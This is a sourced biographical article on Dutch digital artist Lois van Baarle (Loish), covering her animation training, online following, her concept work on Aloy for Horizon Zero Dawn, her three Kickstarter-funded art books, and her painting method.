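# The career of Lois van Baarle (Loish), Dutch digital artist and character designer

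## Animation training and the growth of an online audience

Lois van Baarle, known online as Loish, is a digital artist and character designer who was born in the Netherlands in 1985 and is based in Utrecht. She is best known for warmly lit paintings of women with flowing hair, which she has posted online since her teens, and for helping to design Aloy, the heroine of the video game *Horizon Zero Dawn*. She has also published three art books and teaches through Patreon, where followers pay creators a regular subscription. Design You Trust's October 2026 profile, *Dutch Digital Artist Creates The Most Warm, Ethereal Artworks You Will Ever*, credits her with pioneering digital painting techniques. That is generous, since by her own account she learned a good deal from artists who were already painting digitally when she came online.

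Van Baarle earns her living from digital painting, character design and concept art, but her degrees are in animation, and she taught herself to paint digitally. Digital painting is done on a computer or tablet with software such as Photoshop or Procreate. Character designers decide how a character in a game, film or toy line will look before anyone models or animates it. Concept art consists of drawings that artists make during production to explore and settle how something will look, so much character design is also concept art.

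### Drawing on her own

Most of the record of van Baarle's early years comes from her own website and interviews. She writes in her website biography that she discovered digital art at 15, through a trial version of Photoshop and through oekaki boards, which were early web forums with a simple built-in drawing program. In her FAQ, *Digital Art*, she writes that she drew with a mouse at 15 and got her first tablet at 16, but in Culture Trip's *Digital Art And Process* (2016) she said she got the tablet at 15. She mentions in Beautiful Bizarre's *An Interview with Lois van Baarle (Loish)* that her high school's art department owned drawing tablets, which may explain the difference.

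The sources disagree more widely about the year she started. She turned 15 in October 2000, yet the same FAQ twice dates the start of her digital work to 2003, when she was 17 for most of the year. *SHAPING LOISH* (Hatton, 2023), an interview for the magazine *ImagineFX*, also dates her discovery of oekaki boards to 2003. The accounts don't quite fit together even if she experimented at 15 and began posting in 2003, because the biography places the oekaki boards at 15 as well, and the FAQ gives 2003 as the year she learned Photoshop. The later date has somewhat more support, since most of the old drawings she has put back online come from 2003 to 2005, and she counts about six years of posting before she left art school in 2009. On either date, she had been showing work in public for years before she had a degree.

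She learned by drawing a lot. In *Tips & advice*, a page on her website that seems to predate the current FAQ, she says she improved fastest in her last two years of high school, when she drew four or five pictures a day and spent every free minute at the screen. She made many small drawings rather than a few elaborate ones. Her earliest Photoshop pictures were simple, drawn with the mouse and blended with the smudge tool, a technique she now advises against.

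### Influences

Van Baarle credits Alphonse Mucha more than any other influence. Mucha was a Czech poster artist whose work helped define Art Nouveau, the decorative style of around 1900 built on curving lines and plant forms. Design You Trust's *Beautiful Feminine Illustrations By Lois Van Baarle* (2019) reprints a remark from an older interview in which she says that finding Mucha's work at about 16 really got her started. She told Culture Trip that she took elegant composition and a "decorative femininity" from it. The sweeping long hair and loose clothing in her paintings plausibly come from his posters.

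She discovered Japanese manga and animation at around the same time, along with the work of Korean character designers. Their influence was partly technical, since they pushed her to learn how to achieve a painterly finish with digital tools. Disney films had influenced her earlier, in childhood. *The Little Mermaid* mattered most, and she drew a lot of fan art of its heroine, Ariel, in her first years of working digitally. She also lists French comic artists as influences, particularly Aurore BlackCat, but doesn't say what she learned from them.

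In the FAQ she says that her style came from mixing these sources, and that other people noticed it before she did. She thinks being self-taught sped up the process because she had to find her own solutions to problems. Her third book, *The Style of Loish*, covers this at length. She first drew a character called No Girl in 2004, and twelve years later she told Culture Trip that the character still embodied her visual style, despite everything that had changed. If she is right, the core of the style was in place when she was 18 or 19, around the time she started art school.

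### Ghent and the HKU

Van Baarle told Hatton that for much of her childhood people said a career in art wasn't possible, so she treated drawing as a hobby. By her final year of high school, she had decided she liked it too much to do anything else. She chose animation because animators learn many skills, including storyboarding, backgrounds and character design, and she expected that range to be useful later.

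Van Baarle spent one year at KASK, an art school in Ghent, Belgium, and then four years at the HKU, the Utrecht School of the Arts, which taught its animation course in Hilversum. She graduated in 2009. The FAQ lists two qualifications, a European Media Master of Arts and a Bachelor in Design, while the shorter biography mentions only the master's.

In *Tips & advice*, Van Baarle describes her time at the HKU, from 2005 to 2009, as chaotic. She says teachers gave many assignments but little training in how to do them. The lack of technical instruction disappointed her, and she wouldn't recommend the school to anyone who wants to become a skilled animator, though she limits this judgement to her own years there. The loose structure suited her personally because it left a lot of time for her own projects. In the current FAQ, she leaves out the criticism and says only that she graduated too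 long ago to advise anyone on where to study.

Art school mostly gave her professional habits. She learned to handle varied projects and deadlines, work in larger teams, and explain and defend her creative choices. She also met the people who became her network as a freelancer, which she values most. In both versions of her advice, she says that a career in art doesn't require the degree. She cites her own career, in which most of her income has come from the kind of art she was making outside school. This is a reasonable point, but her network was a substantial benefit of the course, and she can't know how she would have fared without it.

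### Trichrome Blue

The main work of her student years is *Trichrome Blue*, a four-minute animated short that she completed in 2009 as her graduation project. It grew out of her master's thesis, *Entertain Me: The Added Value of Animated Shorts as Advertisements*, which examined two advertising campaigns built around animations longer than a television spot. She concluded that animation was perfect for presenting an idealised version of a product, and that it helped to hide the companies' low-wage factory work and unsustainable practices.

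The film presents this argument through a fictional company, Trichrome, which sells experiences in the form of a colour. Customers who consume the colour enter an ideal world and become better versions of themselves, but the effect soon wears off and they feel empty and worthless. *Trichrome Blue* is the company's advertisement for one of its three products. Marcel Janssen wrote the music.

Van Baarle reports that the project won the HKU's 2009 award for most innovative graduation project. *Biography of Lois van Baarle*, from Storyworld, the Dutch museum of comics, animation and games, also mentions an HKU award and says that various animation festivals showed the film, but doesn't name them. The Netherlands Film Festival's archive of work shown at past editions provides an independent record of one screening. Its entry, *Trichrome Blue*, lists the film under the 2011 edition, names van Baarle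 as director and the HKU as production company, and describes the film as a short for an imaginary product, inspired by virals.

She planned two sequels, *Trichrome Red* and *Trichrome Yellow*, and drew designs for both. In about 2017 she told Beautiful Bizarre that she was still working on them. In ArtStation Magazine's *Exclusive Interview* in 2018, she named the project as one of her favourites and hoped to find time to finish it. She has made neither film and says she no longer animates. She explained to Beautiful Bizarre that animation was slow and expensive, whereas she could work on an illustration in short stretches and then sell it as a print. She added that clients mostly hired her for illustration and concept art, and that her illustrations drew more interest online.

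### How the audience grew

That interest had been growing since before art school, and it began by accident. Van Baarle, a fan of the cartoon series *The Powerpuff Girls*, was browsing fan pages when she found one with a built-in drawing program. On this kind of site, called an oekaki board, users drew in the browser, posted their drawings and read each other's comments. She told Hatton that the skill of some of the artists there astonished her, and that she spent hours on their personal websites, which showed quick doodles alongside finished pieces. Drawing became a social activity for her, and she drew more than ever.

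Van Baarle then joined DeviantArt, a website launched in 2000 where artists post work and comment on each other's. She noticed that the artists from the boards were posting there and, she told Culture Trip, more or less followed the crowd. Moving with a community presumably meant she didn't have to start from nothing. On DeviantArt she found more artists to learn from, and she later got paid commissions through the site, drawing for private customers between early freelance jobs. From 2004 she also ran her own website, which she first coded by hand in Notepad.

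Van Baarle joined the large social media platforms around the time she graduated. She says in the *Other Activities* section of her FAQ that she branched out to Tumblr, Instagram, Facebook and Twitter in 2009 and 2010, as social media became huge. (Instagram launched in October 2010, so that account can't be older.) By then she had been posting her work online for six years and had already attracted some interest.

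Few dated figures exist for the size of van Baarle's audience. Culture Trip reported in 2016 that she had recently passed one million likes on Facebook. Early in 2021, Creative Bloq's *Superstar artist Loish reveals why making 'bad art' matters* put her Instagram following at 2.2 million. Facebook likes and Instagram followers are different measures, so the two figures don't give a growth rate, and many people are probably counted in both. In October 2026, Design You Trust described a "massive global following" but gave no number, so the 2021 count remains the most recent dated figure.

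Van Baarle attributes her large following to persistence and timing. She posted consistently for so long that the following snowballed, and she started when winning followers was much easier, before algorithms determined which posts people saw and before the platforms filled up with artists. "In many ways, I was in the right place at the right time," she writes in *Other Activities*. Her explanation seems right. Timing alone can't explain her success, since every other artist on DeviantArt in 2003 had the same advantage and few of them ended up with two million followers. But because she started under easier conditions, her route is weak evidence about what would work for someone starting now.

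Her openness about her process probably also helped her audience grow, since it was made up largely of learners. As a beginner, she had found drawing mysterious and believed she needed particular tools to do it properly. She told Beautiful Bizarre that she shares so much about her working method to demystify it for people with the same insecurities. She has also kept her early fan art public, embarrassing or not, because in high school she had wanted to know how the artists she admired had reached their level.

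She sees different platforms as serving different groups. In 2018 she told ArtStation Magazine that Instagram has many younger people and aspiring artists, who are the main audience for her work and want tutorials, books and workshops. Companies use ArtStation, a portfolio website for game and film artists, to look for inspiration and for people to hire. *Tips & advice* adds that Twitter has a great artist community, and that newcomers who go unnoticed on the big sites may do better in forums or on Discord, a group chat service. She recommends choosing two or three platforms and learning how each one works.

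Her most detailed public advice comes from a February 2021 talk at Vertex, an online conference for artists. Creative Bloq's *How to market yourself on social media* (2021) summarises the talk. She compared social media to a busy square where nobody wants a stranger to thrust a picture at them, and argued that many artists mistakenly treat it as a portfolio. Feeds put the newest posts first, so last year's masterpiece attracts little attention and artists have to stay active. Since nobody can produce a masterpiece every day, she suggested filling the gaps with small, casual posts such as polls and Stories. She also thought getting existing followers to talk was more effective than chasing new ones, and she warned artists not to judge their work by its likes.

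Van Baarle mostly keeps politics off her accounts, but she objected publicly to body shaming when a large fitness account on Instagram reposted her drawing of a curvy woman with a disparaging caption. She got the image taken down. She told Beautiful Bizarre that she wants her characters to look comfortable in their own skin, and that the caption had given the picture the opposite message.

Her confidence in social media has dropped since then. The older *Tips & advice* says that she finds work primarily through her online presence and that many clients had followed her since they were students. In the current FAQ, she writes that she used to depend on her following in this way, but that increasingly restrictive algorithms mean it is "not always a reasonable strategy anymore". She had prepared for something like this for years. In the 2021 Creative Bloq interview, she told artists not to rely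 on a single platform and to build a style and identity that they could carry to the next one.

Van Baarle now concentrates on an email newsletter because many of her followers never see what she posts on social media. She sends it a few times a month with new art, news and upcoming events. Subscribers also get access to Loish's Digital Art School, her free library of drawing lessons and exercises.

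## Freelance client work and the design of Aloy

Van Baarle went freelance as soon as she left the HKU in August 2009, but she had been drawing for money since her teens. Her first commissions were usually portraits of the customer, a loved one or a character the customer had invented. She started with low prices and raised them as demand grew.

Van Baarle got what she calls her first real job while she was still at animation school, when a horoscope website hired her to draw each sign of the zodiac as a female superhero. She told ArtStation Magazine that she treated the job like a commission, making a rough sketch, then a rough colour version, then the final picture, and working in the client's comments along the way. Her first job after graduating, a series of short animated films for a Dutch television network, ran in much the same way. She sent rough versions and waited for approval before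 continuing. The pay was quite low, though she says she learned a lot.

Working in steps mostly saves labour, because changing a pose takes minutes in a sketch but can mean starting again in a finished painting. In *Digital Art*, she advises artists who take commissions to show the customer both rough versions and to agree beforehand on how many changes to allow. She also recommends asking for at least half the money in advance and settling what happens if the customer cancels midway, as she says some do.

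Van Baarle thinks many artists charge too little. A freelancer's fee has to cover the drawing and the unpaid hours spent on email, accounts and social media. She suggests starting with a high quote, since clients rarely accept a higher one later. She tells artists never to work for "exposure". Her own sketches and illustrations have brought her the most exposure, so she would spend any unpaid time on a personal project.

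It took her a long time to become confident about prices. Her early jobs varied widely, were often badly paid and didn't always suit her, and sometimes she had no work for months. She filled the gaps with the DeviantArt commissions and with personal work that kept her online presence growing. Although she already had an audience when she graduated, she estimates that it took about five years to get a steady stream of interesting, well-paid work, which would be around 2014.

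### From web games to large clients

After the odd jobs in animation, van Baarle moved on to concept art for web-based games, and then to character design for animation, toys and big-budget video games. Storyworld names two of the smaller games she worked on, *The Stanwick Legacy* (2012) and *Mercy of the Gallows* (2013), and mentions television commercials and documentaries without giving titles.

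Both are hidden-object games, in which the player searches detailed scenes for items and solves puzzles to advance the story. In the first, offered for PC on Big Fish Games' *Youda Mystery* page, a woman called Emma inherits a manor and finds that it isn't as abandoned as she thought. The second is a pirate story with a ghost, and its full title on MobyGames is *Legacy Tales: Mercy of the Gallows*. Gamezebo's *Legacy Tales* review calls it "instantly striking". None of these sources describes van Baarle's part, so it is unclear how much of that is her work. She may not have designed characters at all, since hidden-object games depend heavily on painted scenery.

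Her later clients are much bigger, but even less is publicly documented about what she did for them. On her website, van Baarle lists character designs for LEGO, Guerrilla Games, Amazon, the games publisher EA and Coca-Cola. In an interview with the print shop Society6, she called the Amazon client "Amazon Web Systems", presumably Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud-computing business. ArtStation Magazine adds Autodesk and Blizzard Entertainment, and *Loish*, a profile on the drawing-course site 21 Draw, adds Psyop and Nick Jr. *LOISH*, by the Dutch event organiser Playgrounds, also mentions Submarine Channel and Sony. Sony published Guerrilla's *Horizon Zero Dawn*, so the Sony credit may refer to her work for Guerrilla.

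*Horizon Zero Dawn* is the only project linked to a client in any of these lists, probably because of non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid artists to show or discuss their work without the client's consent.

Van Baarle says she starts client work with very simple sketches, mainly to see what the client responds to. Some clients care most about a character's overall look, while others focus on details or on how stylised the drawing is, so she keeps everything rough until she knows what they want. She advises other freelancers to put rough work in their portfolios too, including things they can draw in half an hour, because clients usually have a tight deadline or a small budget.

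### Aloy before van Baarle

*Horizon Zero Dawn* takes place about a thousand years from now, in a North America where people live in tribes and animal-like machines roam. Guerrilla Games, an Amsterdam studio previously known for the *Killzone* shooters, released it for the PlayStation 4 in 2017. The player controls Aloy, a young hunter whose tribe cast her out as a small child.

Aloy predates van Baarle's involvement by about three years. Guerrilla first pitched the game internally in 2010, and PlayStation Blog's *Horizon Zero Dawn* describes Aloy as its star from then on. In PlayStation Blog's *The creation of Horizon Zero Dawn’s Aloy, as told by Guerrilla Games* (2017), narrative director John Gonzalez recalled an image from the initial concept art of a young hunter with red hair, sitting on a hillside above a valley of ruins. In Vice's *Assembling Aloy*, he said the image was part of art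 director Jan-Bart van Beek's first concept for the game's world. Managing director Hermen Hulst told PlayStation Blog (2016) that the team had settled on a young red-headed woman "from day one".

Gonzalez said Aloy had no story or defined personality when he joined, about three and a half years before he spoke to Vice around the game's release. That puts his arrival at roughly the same time as van Baarle's. Game director Mathijs de Jonge said the team didn't know at first what the rules of the world would be, only that Aloy had to be agile and contrast with both the machines and the lush landscape.

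Guerrilla has given somewhat different accounts of how smoothly Aloy's design went. Hulst called her creation "relatively constant" in 2016, but the studio also described it as long and difficult, with many iterations. In a conversation reported in Wccftech's *Guerrilla* (2017), Hulst said she came together "relatively late" in six years of work. Her role in the game probably stayed fixed while her look and personality kept changing.

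### What van Baarle contributed

In 2013, Guerrilla asked van Baarle to help develop Aloy. In Patreon's *Loish finds the sweet spot between career and self-expression* (2020), she says the studio had just run a focus test of its existing designs, and the feedback was that the heroine was "too princessy", too young, too pretty and too perfect.

She seems an odd choice to fix that problem, because so much of her own work drew on *The Little Mermaid* and Mucha's decorative women. She cites the project as proof that she could make "girly art" at a massive level. Perhaps Guerrilla wanted a tougher heroine who would still be appealing to look at, and hired her because she had been drawing young women for a decade. Neither she nor the studio explains the choice in these accounts.

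The focus-test story relies on van Baarle's account, which she gave seven years after the event. Guerrilla's articles about Aloy mention neither the test nor van Baarle. Hulst said in 2016, "We didn't want a Disney type princess", which fits her version well. But he was talking mainly about Aloy's personality, and he presented this as the studio's intention from the start.

Some of van Baarle's drawings of Aloy are public. ArtStation Magazine used her Aloy concepts to illustrate its 2018 interview, and at least one early concept seems to be in the game's art book. The evidence is a forum post, *Early Concept Aloy*, by a fan who found a PDF of the book among the game's files and made a 3D sculpture from a drawing credited there to Loish. The fan added goggles from other Aloy concepts on van Baarle's website. The post is a minor source, though the fan had no obvious reason to invent the credit.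 The PDF may be a version of the printed art book, *The Art of Horizon Zero Dawn* by Davies (2017).

It is much harder to establish what she changed, because neither her interviews nor Guerrilla's articles link any feature of the finished Aloy to a particular drawing of hers. The only evidence is the complaints from the focus test, which she started from, and the final design in the game. If the concept in the art book was an early one, the design presumably changed after it.

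Aloy's face, at least, came from the actress Hannah Hoekstra. Hulst said that one of Guerrilla's producers noticed her while watching a Dutch film. Ashly Burch supplied the voice, and parkour actors performed the movements. Casting must therefore have settled part of the "too pretty, too perfect" complaint. If van Baarle's ideas did survive into the game, they are probably in Aloy's hair, clothes, build and posture.

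Many other artists worked on the game. ArtStation Magazine's *Guerrilla Games Horizon Zero Dawn Art Blast* (2017) presented work by 29 of the studio's own artists, from concept art to animation, and named Roland IJzermans as lead concept artist. Kotaku's *The Art of Horizon Zero Dawn* also shows images by Karakter, an outside design studio. Creative Uncut's fan gallery, *Horizon Zero Dawn Art*, credits a dozen artists, not including van Baarle, but its list isn't the game's full credits.

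Bastien Ramisse, Guerrilla's lead character artist, has worked on Aloy since the beginning. In a PlayStation Blog article about the sequel, *Horizon Forbidden West*, he attributes her look to a long collaboration with unnamed "talented artists". Playgrounds calls van Baarle "one of the concept artists involved in developing Aloy", and the evidence supports no stronger claim about her role.

### From concept art to 3D model

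A concept drawing goes through several more departments before a player sees the character. Guerrilla explained the process in a 2017 article for PlayStation Blog, using as an example Gildun, a clumsy fortune hunter from the game's expansion *The Frozen Wilds*.

Gildun was created for a quest in which the designers wanted the player to explore an old dam. They needed a character who had broken the dam or was trying to repair it. The writers gave him a personality and sent an outline to the concept artists. Because he belonged to a tribe from a warmer region, the artists added padding and a fur lining to an earlier clothing design for that tribe.

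The character artists then built a 3D model from the concept art. Character art director Dan Calvert described this as a balancing act, because the model needed realistic proportions and materials but had to keep the appeal of the concept art, which can be slightly exaggerated. The first version had 140,000 polygons, the small flat shapes that make up a model's surface. Animators gave the model a rig, a skeleton of movable joints, and attached the surface so that it moved with the joints. They added 108 joints to the basic skeleton, partly to make clothing and muscles move more naturally. The team scanned and rigged the face separately. For Gildun's main scenes, they recorded actor Donovan Patton's body, face and voice together.

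Aloy's development was surely messier, since the team was still inventing the game. But her concept art had to be adapted in the same way, and van Baarle's flowing, stylised figures would have needed a lot of changes to suit such a realistic game.

### Why she cut back

Van Baarle told Patreon that some of her best pieces came from jobs for large companies, because the clients always pushed her further. But hardly anyone saw much of this work, because NDAs kept it "in a vault". Even years later, some clients refused to release it in case they found a use for it. She said she doesn't feel satisfied when she makes something and nobody sees it. The secrecy probably hurt her professionally too, since she had built her career on showing people her work.

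Aloy was one of van Baarle's better client projects because she could eventually publish her concepts. Even so, she joined the project in 2013, and the public did not see the character until June 2015.

Client work also took up the time she had once spent on her own drawing. She stopped making studies and rough gesture sketches, drew less in her sketchbook and no longer had time to develop her own female characters, as she had done since high school. She had told Society6 that drawing for a living risked making her lose touch with the passion she had for it as a child, and that she did personal work to prevent this.

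As her career took off, Van Baarle worked so hard to meet clients' unrealistic deadlines that she developed tendonitis in her arm and couldn't draw for two months. In 2018 she told ArtStation Magazine that this was one of her biggest learning experiences, but didn't say when it happened or who the clients were. Since then, she has tried to notice when she is absorbing a client's stress and to accept that she can only produce so much in a day.

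By 2020 she had only a few commercial clients left and could afford to turn work down because she had a regular income from her followers on Patreon. She said that the main skill for an artist with plenty of offers is saying no. She also said that a company is still mainly trying to make money, however close an artist feels to its project.

Van Baarle seems to have cut back a lot on client work without stopping. Her current FAQ doesn't list it among her sources of income, but it also says she no longer takes private commissions because her schedule is full of client work and personal projects. Her website biography still says that she designs characters for clients all over the world.

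## Three art books and their crowdfunding

Van Baarle has published three books of her own art with the British company 3dtotal: *The Art of Loish* (2016), *The Sketchbook of Loish* (2018) and *The Style of Loish* (2022). All three raised money on Kickstarter, a website where backers pledge money in advance to fund a project. 3dtotal contributed its experience in publishing and crowdfunding, while van Baarle brought in most of the customers.

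### What the publisher did

Followers regularly asked van Baarle whether she had an art book. In her text for the first campaign, which appears in Concept Art World's *The Art of Loish*, she says she had been planning one for three years and had researched options. She hoped to make it with the help of 3dtotal's expertise in digital art books and Kickstarter.

3dtotal began in 1999 as a resource website for 3D artists, according to the company profile in Allstora's *The Sketchbook of Loish*. A longer profile in IndiePubs' *The Art of Loish* says the company worked with the publisher Focal Press for five years, then launched its own publishing arm in early 2010. Many of its books, such as *Beginner's Guide to Digital Painting in Photoshop*, teach a skill, and van Baarle's books also contain a good deal of teaching.

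The company also had experience with Kickstarter. In November 2013, nearly two years before van Baarle's first campaign, Pixologic's *Painting Outside The Lines* (2013) announced campaigns with 3dtotal for an art book and a character bust by the film concept designer Loic Zimmermann. 3dtotal still runs Kickstarter campaigns with artists, including one in 2025 for *Unfurl*, a book by the Ukrainian artist Christina Tzyhuk.

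Van Baarle writes on her website that 3dtotal did much of the complicated work, including setting up the Kickstarter, laying out the books, and arranging the printing, packaging, delivery and customer service. She therefore declines to advise other artists on those tasks. Because she had this help, her campaigns are poor evidence that an artist with a large following can publish a book alone.

Van Baarle advises artists to treat a campaign as a test of whether people want the product, to keep the number of reward tiers small, and to leave spare time in the schedule for jobs such as replacing lost parcels. She also warns them to plan for raising more than the goal, because success can bring a lot of extra work. After her first campaign, 3dtotal had to send rewards to more than 7,000 people.

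### The first two campaigns

3dtotal and van Baarle launched a Kickstarter campaign for *The Art of Loish* in August 2015 with a goal of £20,000. Kickstarter collects pledges only if a campaign reaches its goal by the deadline, so a low goal makes failure unlikely. Van Baarle's website biography, *Lois van Baarle*, says the campaign reached its goal in under two hours. Parka Blogs, an art-book review site, reported at the time that pledges had passed three times the goal within two hours. That is over £60,000, about a quarter of the total when the campaign closed on 25 September.

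The second campaign, for *The Sketchbook of Loish*, had the same goal and was even quicker, reaching £20,000 in less than five minutes, according to Parka Blogs. Forum member kevin-longueil wrote in *Loish Kickstarter*, on an illustrators' forum, that many of the reward tiers had already closed.

The totals for the first campaign come from van Baarle's page on the book, *The Art of Loish*. The totals for the second come from BackerKit's page of campaign statistics, *The Sketchbook of Loish*. The average for 2015 is the total divided by the number of backers.

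| | *The Art of Loish* | *The Sketchbook of Loish* | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campaign | August to 25 September 2015 | 12 September to 12 October 2017 | |
| Goal | £20,000 | £20,000 | none |
| Backers | 7,663 | 9,665 | +26% |
| Pledged | £246,490 | £383,404 | +56% |
| Average pledge | £32.17 | £39.67 | +23% |

At the 2015 average pledge, about 620 backers would have met the £20,000 goal. Van Baarle had around a million Facebook followers, so the goal was never a serious test of demand. Even 7,663 backers were less than 1% of that following, a fairly modest number of advance buyers for an audience that size.

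From 2015 to 2017, the amount raised grew about twice as fast as the number of backers. If the 2017 backers had pledged the 2015 average, the second campaign would have raised about £311,000. The other £72,500, slightly more than half of the total increase, came from larger pledges.

It isn't clear why people pledged more. The extras don't obviously explain it. The first Kickstarter edition came with a signed print, a card set and a bookmark, and the second with bookmarks, stickers, a card set and a colouring book. The exchange rate may be part of the answer. The pound fell after the Brexit referendum, and in autumn 2017 it was worth roughly 13% less against the dollar than in autumn 2015. In dollars, the average pledge rose only from about $49 to about $53. How much this matters depends on how many backers lived abroad, but the rise in pounds probably overstates how much more generous her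 followers had become.

The two campaigns raised about £630,000 in total, but van Baarle earned much less than that. Kickstarter keeps 5% of the money a successful campaign raises, and card processing takes a few per cent more. 3dtotal then had to print, pack and post thousands of hardbacks. Van Baarle's share of the rest isn't public.

### *The Art of Loish*

The first book is an overview of van Baarle's career up to 2016, with 152 pages of digital paintings, sketches, character designs and speedpaints (quick, loose paintings). In *The Art of Loish*, a review for Creative Bloq, May gives the length as 156 pages and traces the book's path from van Baarle's first childhood drawings through early digital experiments and student projects to her client work. Parka Blogs' *Book Review* also mentions storyboards and colour studies, as well as two tutorials and some quick tips at the back.

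May gave the book ten out of ten and especially praised the mixture of softness and intensity in its portraits of wide-eyed young women. The Parka Blogs reviewer liked the large reproductions on non-glossy paper, found van Baarle's explanations of her process insightful, and hoped for a second volume.

Neither review criticises the book, and neither reviewer was entirely disinterested. Parka Blogs discloses that it earns a commission when readers buy through its links. Creative Bloq has been promoting van Baarle for years. Pattillo's 2017 notice of her second campaign, *Loish's new Kickstarter has launched!*, called her an "IFX favourite", meaning a favourite of *ImagineFX* magazine. The reviews are therefore more useful for describing the book than for judging its quality.

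Van Baarle wanted the writing to matter as much as the pictures. She told Creative Bloq that she had tried to put her own voice into the book and explain how she thinks, and that buyers felt they had connected with her. This may be why the books suited her audience so well. Her followers could already see most of her finished paintings online for free, so a book of paintings alone would have offered them little more than good printing.

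The book has since come out in Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. The other two books' pages on her website don't mention any translations.

### *The Sketchbook of Loish*

The second book, also 152 pages long, focuses on sketches and other rough work. The first had shown some sketches, but as steps toward finished pictures. Van Baarle's page *The Sketchbook of Loish* lists sketchbook drawings, speedpaints, studies and rough versions of her digital paintings. Allstora's description also lists landscapes, studies from reference, and a chapter that follows her personal concepts from initial ideas through sketches to a final design.

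The two tutorials are more specialised as well. One covers character construction and the other digital sketching, according to the *Sketchbook of Loish* page on the website of Mekanik Strip, a Belgian comic shop. The page lists the release date as 4 April 2018. The book also includes quick tips on capturing movement, varying line thickness, shading, and using textured brushes.

These descriptions come from people selling the book, but they suggest a real change of emphasis. In the forum thread about the campaign, kevin-longueil admired the "quiet beauty" of van Baarle's work and said it had no dynamic poses. That is true of many of her finished paintings, in which a woman stands or sits still and most of the movement is in her hair. A book about gesture and sketching for animation let her show livelier drawing. It also put into print some of the studies and quick sketches that client work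 had left her less time for.

### *The Style of Loish*

Van Baarle funded the third book through Kickstarter too. She said so during the campaign in *Stylization Exercise with Loish (Livestream)*, a lesson for the drawing-course site Proko, and 3dtotal calls the book "Kickstarter-funded" on its *VODCAST* page. Neither source gives a total, so it's unclear whether pledges kept growing. One viewer of the livestream hoped the campaign would reach its stretch goal for a deck of cards, an extra promised if pledges passed a higher figure, so the organisers were evidently aiming beyond the basic sum again.

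*The Style of Loish* came out in Britain on 22 July 2022, according to The Portobello Bookshop. At 168 pages, it is slightly longer than the first two books. It is also more expensive, as 3dtotal charges £30 for a copy with a signed bookplate and £22.99 for each of the earlier books.

Van Baarle said in the livestream that she had wanted a series of three since making the first book. It would convey "not just how I create, but why I create", and the third book would go further into the "why". She had sounded less certain in a 2020 interview that Creative Bloq published in 2021, when she said only that she was thinking about a third book and had a self-help theme in mind. She may well have hoped for a trilogy all along without being committed to it.

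The finished book keeps part of the self-help idea. 3dtotal's *The Style of Loish* has chapters on how van Baarle creates volume, chooses colour, establishes flow and picks her subjects, along with an account of when and how her style formed. Exercises then help readers identify, understand and develop their own style. Readers of the earlier books learned mostly by seeing how she works, while the exercises in this one have them examine their own drawings. The self-help still seems to be mostly about artistic choices and largely leaves out the rest of an artist's life.

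The project is in some tension with van Baarle's advice in *Developing my own style* to work intuitively and avoid overthinking drawings. She also recommends taking inspiration from more than one or two sources. If a style comes from years of drawing what feels good, it is unclear how much a set of exercises can do to produce one. Perhaps the exercises work better for helping artists notice a style they already have, as other people noticed hers.

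Like the others, the third book has two detailed tutorials. Van Baarle describes it as completing the trilogy, and there is no sign of a fourth. Her *FREE RESOURCES* page and 3dtotal's shop both list the same three art books. The shop's other Loish products are a free downloadable colouring book, an out-of-print pack of playing cards from the *Sketchbook*, and two issues of the magazine *Character Design Quarterly* that feature her.

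### Sales

The only sales figures come from the publisher, 3dtotal, and they cover the first two books together. The blurb for the third book, *The Style of Loish*, on the website of the Australian bookseller NewSouth Books gives combined sales of over 85,000 copies. 3dtotal's own shop now gives over 95,000. The publisher doesn't date either figure or explain what it counts, so it is unclear whether the totals include translations.

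If the claim of 95,000 copies is roughly right, most sales came after the campaigns, through 3dtotal and bookshops. The first two books had 17,328 backers between them, counting people who backed both twice. At one copy each, they would account for about 18% of the total. Some backers surely ordered more than one copy and others may have ordered none, but the share would have to be far higher to change the conclusion. Kickstarter paid for the books and gave them a very public launch. The rise from 85,000 to 95,000 also suggests that the older books were still selling years after they came out.

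### An exhibition in Groningen

*The Art of Loish* was also the title of an exhibition at Storyworld, the comics museum in Groningen. Discover Groningen's *Storyworld* (2026) gives its dates as 11 January to 5 April. The article is dated May 2026, but the exhibition took place in 2020, the year the museum opened. Van Baarle was a guest at the opening on 11 January, where visitors could watch her draw.

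*Wat vind je waar?* (2020), a leaflet from Forum Groningen, the cultural centre that houses the museum, confirms the closing date and calls van Baarle the pride of the Netherlands in digital art. It also lists Aloy, Donald Duck and Batman among the characters whose makers' secrets visitors could discover in the museum. Storyworld's online biography of van Baarle does not mention the exhibition, and it is unclear how closely the exhibition followed the book.

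The exhibition almost certainly closed early. *Broerstraat 5* (2020), a University of Groningen magazine, reported that the Forum closed temporarily on 13 March because of the coronavirus epidemic. Unless the museum extended the run after reopening, the exhibition lasted about nine of its planned twelve weeks. The Forum had welcomed its millionth visitor at the start of that month, but that count includes everyone who came to the building, including its library and cinemas, so it is a poor measure of how many people saw van Baarle's work.

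## Painting method, teaching and income from followers

Writing tutorials for her books led van Baarle to take up teaching as a second occupation. She says in her website biography that the books made her realise she enjoyed sharing what she knew about drawing. She began giving workshops and lectures, found that she loved teaching, and set up her Patreon page as a result. She mostly teaches her own way of painting, which starts rough and needs very few tools.

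### From sketch to finished painting

Van Baarle's paintings usually start from a mood, and she says she doesn't really come up with stories. She told Creative Bloq that a sunset or a combination of colours can give her an idea. She then makes three or four rough paintings in one sitting and develops them gradually. She finishes almost all of them, even the weaker ones, because other people may like them and a frustrating picture helps her see which skill she is missing.

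Van Baarle starts with a loose sketch. She writes in *Digital Art* that she puts flow and expression ahead of anatomical precision because a sketch needs energy and movement. The event organiser Playgrounds adds that shapes, movement and direction come first and that she can fill in the details later. This fits her training as an animator. She did study anatomy, switching between memory and reference images so that her figures would be partly realistic and partly cartoony. When a pose gives her trouble, she looks for a photograph or takes one of herself.

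Van Baarle goes straight from the sketch to painting. She used to redraw the sketch in clean lines first, as many digital artists do, but she found it boring.

She then makes a rough colour version, usually with two or three layers for the lines, colours and shadows, which work like stacked transparent sheets. She adjusts the colours with the software's editing tools until she likes them. People ask her about this part more than any other, and she answers that she relies on intuition, which probably frustrates some beginners. But mistakes are easy to fix, because she can shift the colours of a whole picture in seconds, while an oil painter who dislikes a colour has to mix another and repaint.

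Once the composition and colours work, she merges the layers and usually does the rest of the painting on a single one. She can then no longer change the shadows, for example, without also changing the colours beneath them. She still prefers to work this way because she loses track of layers, and searching for the right one interrupts her work.

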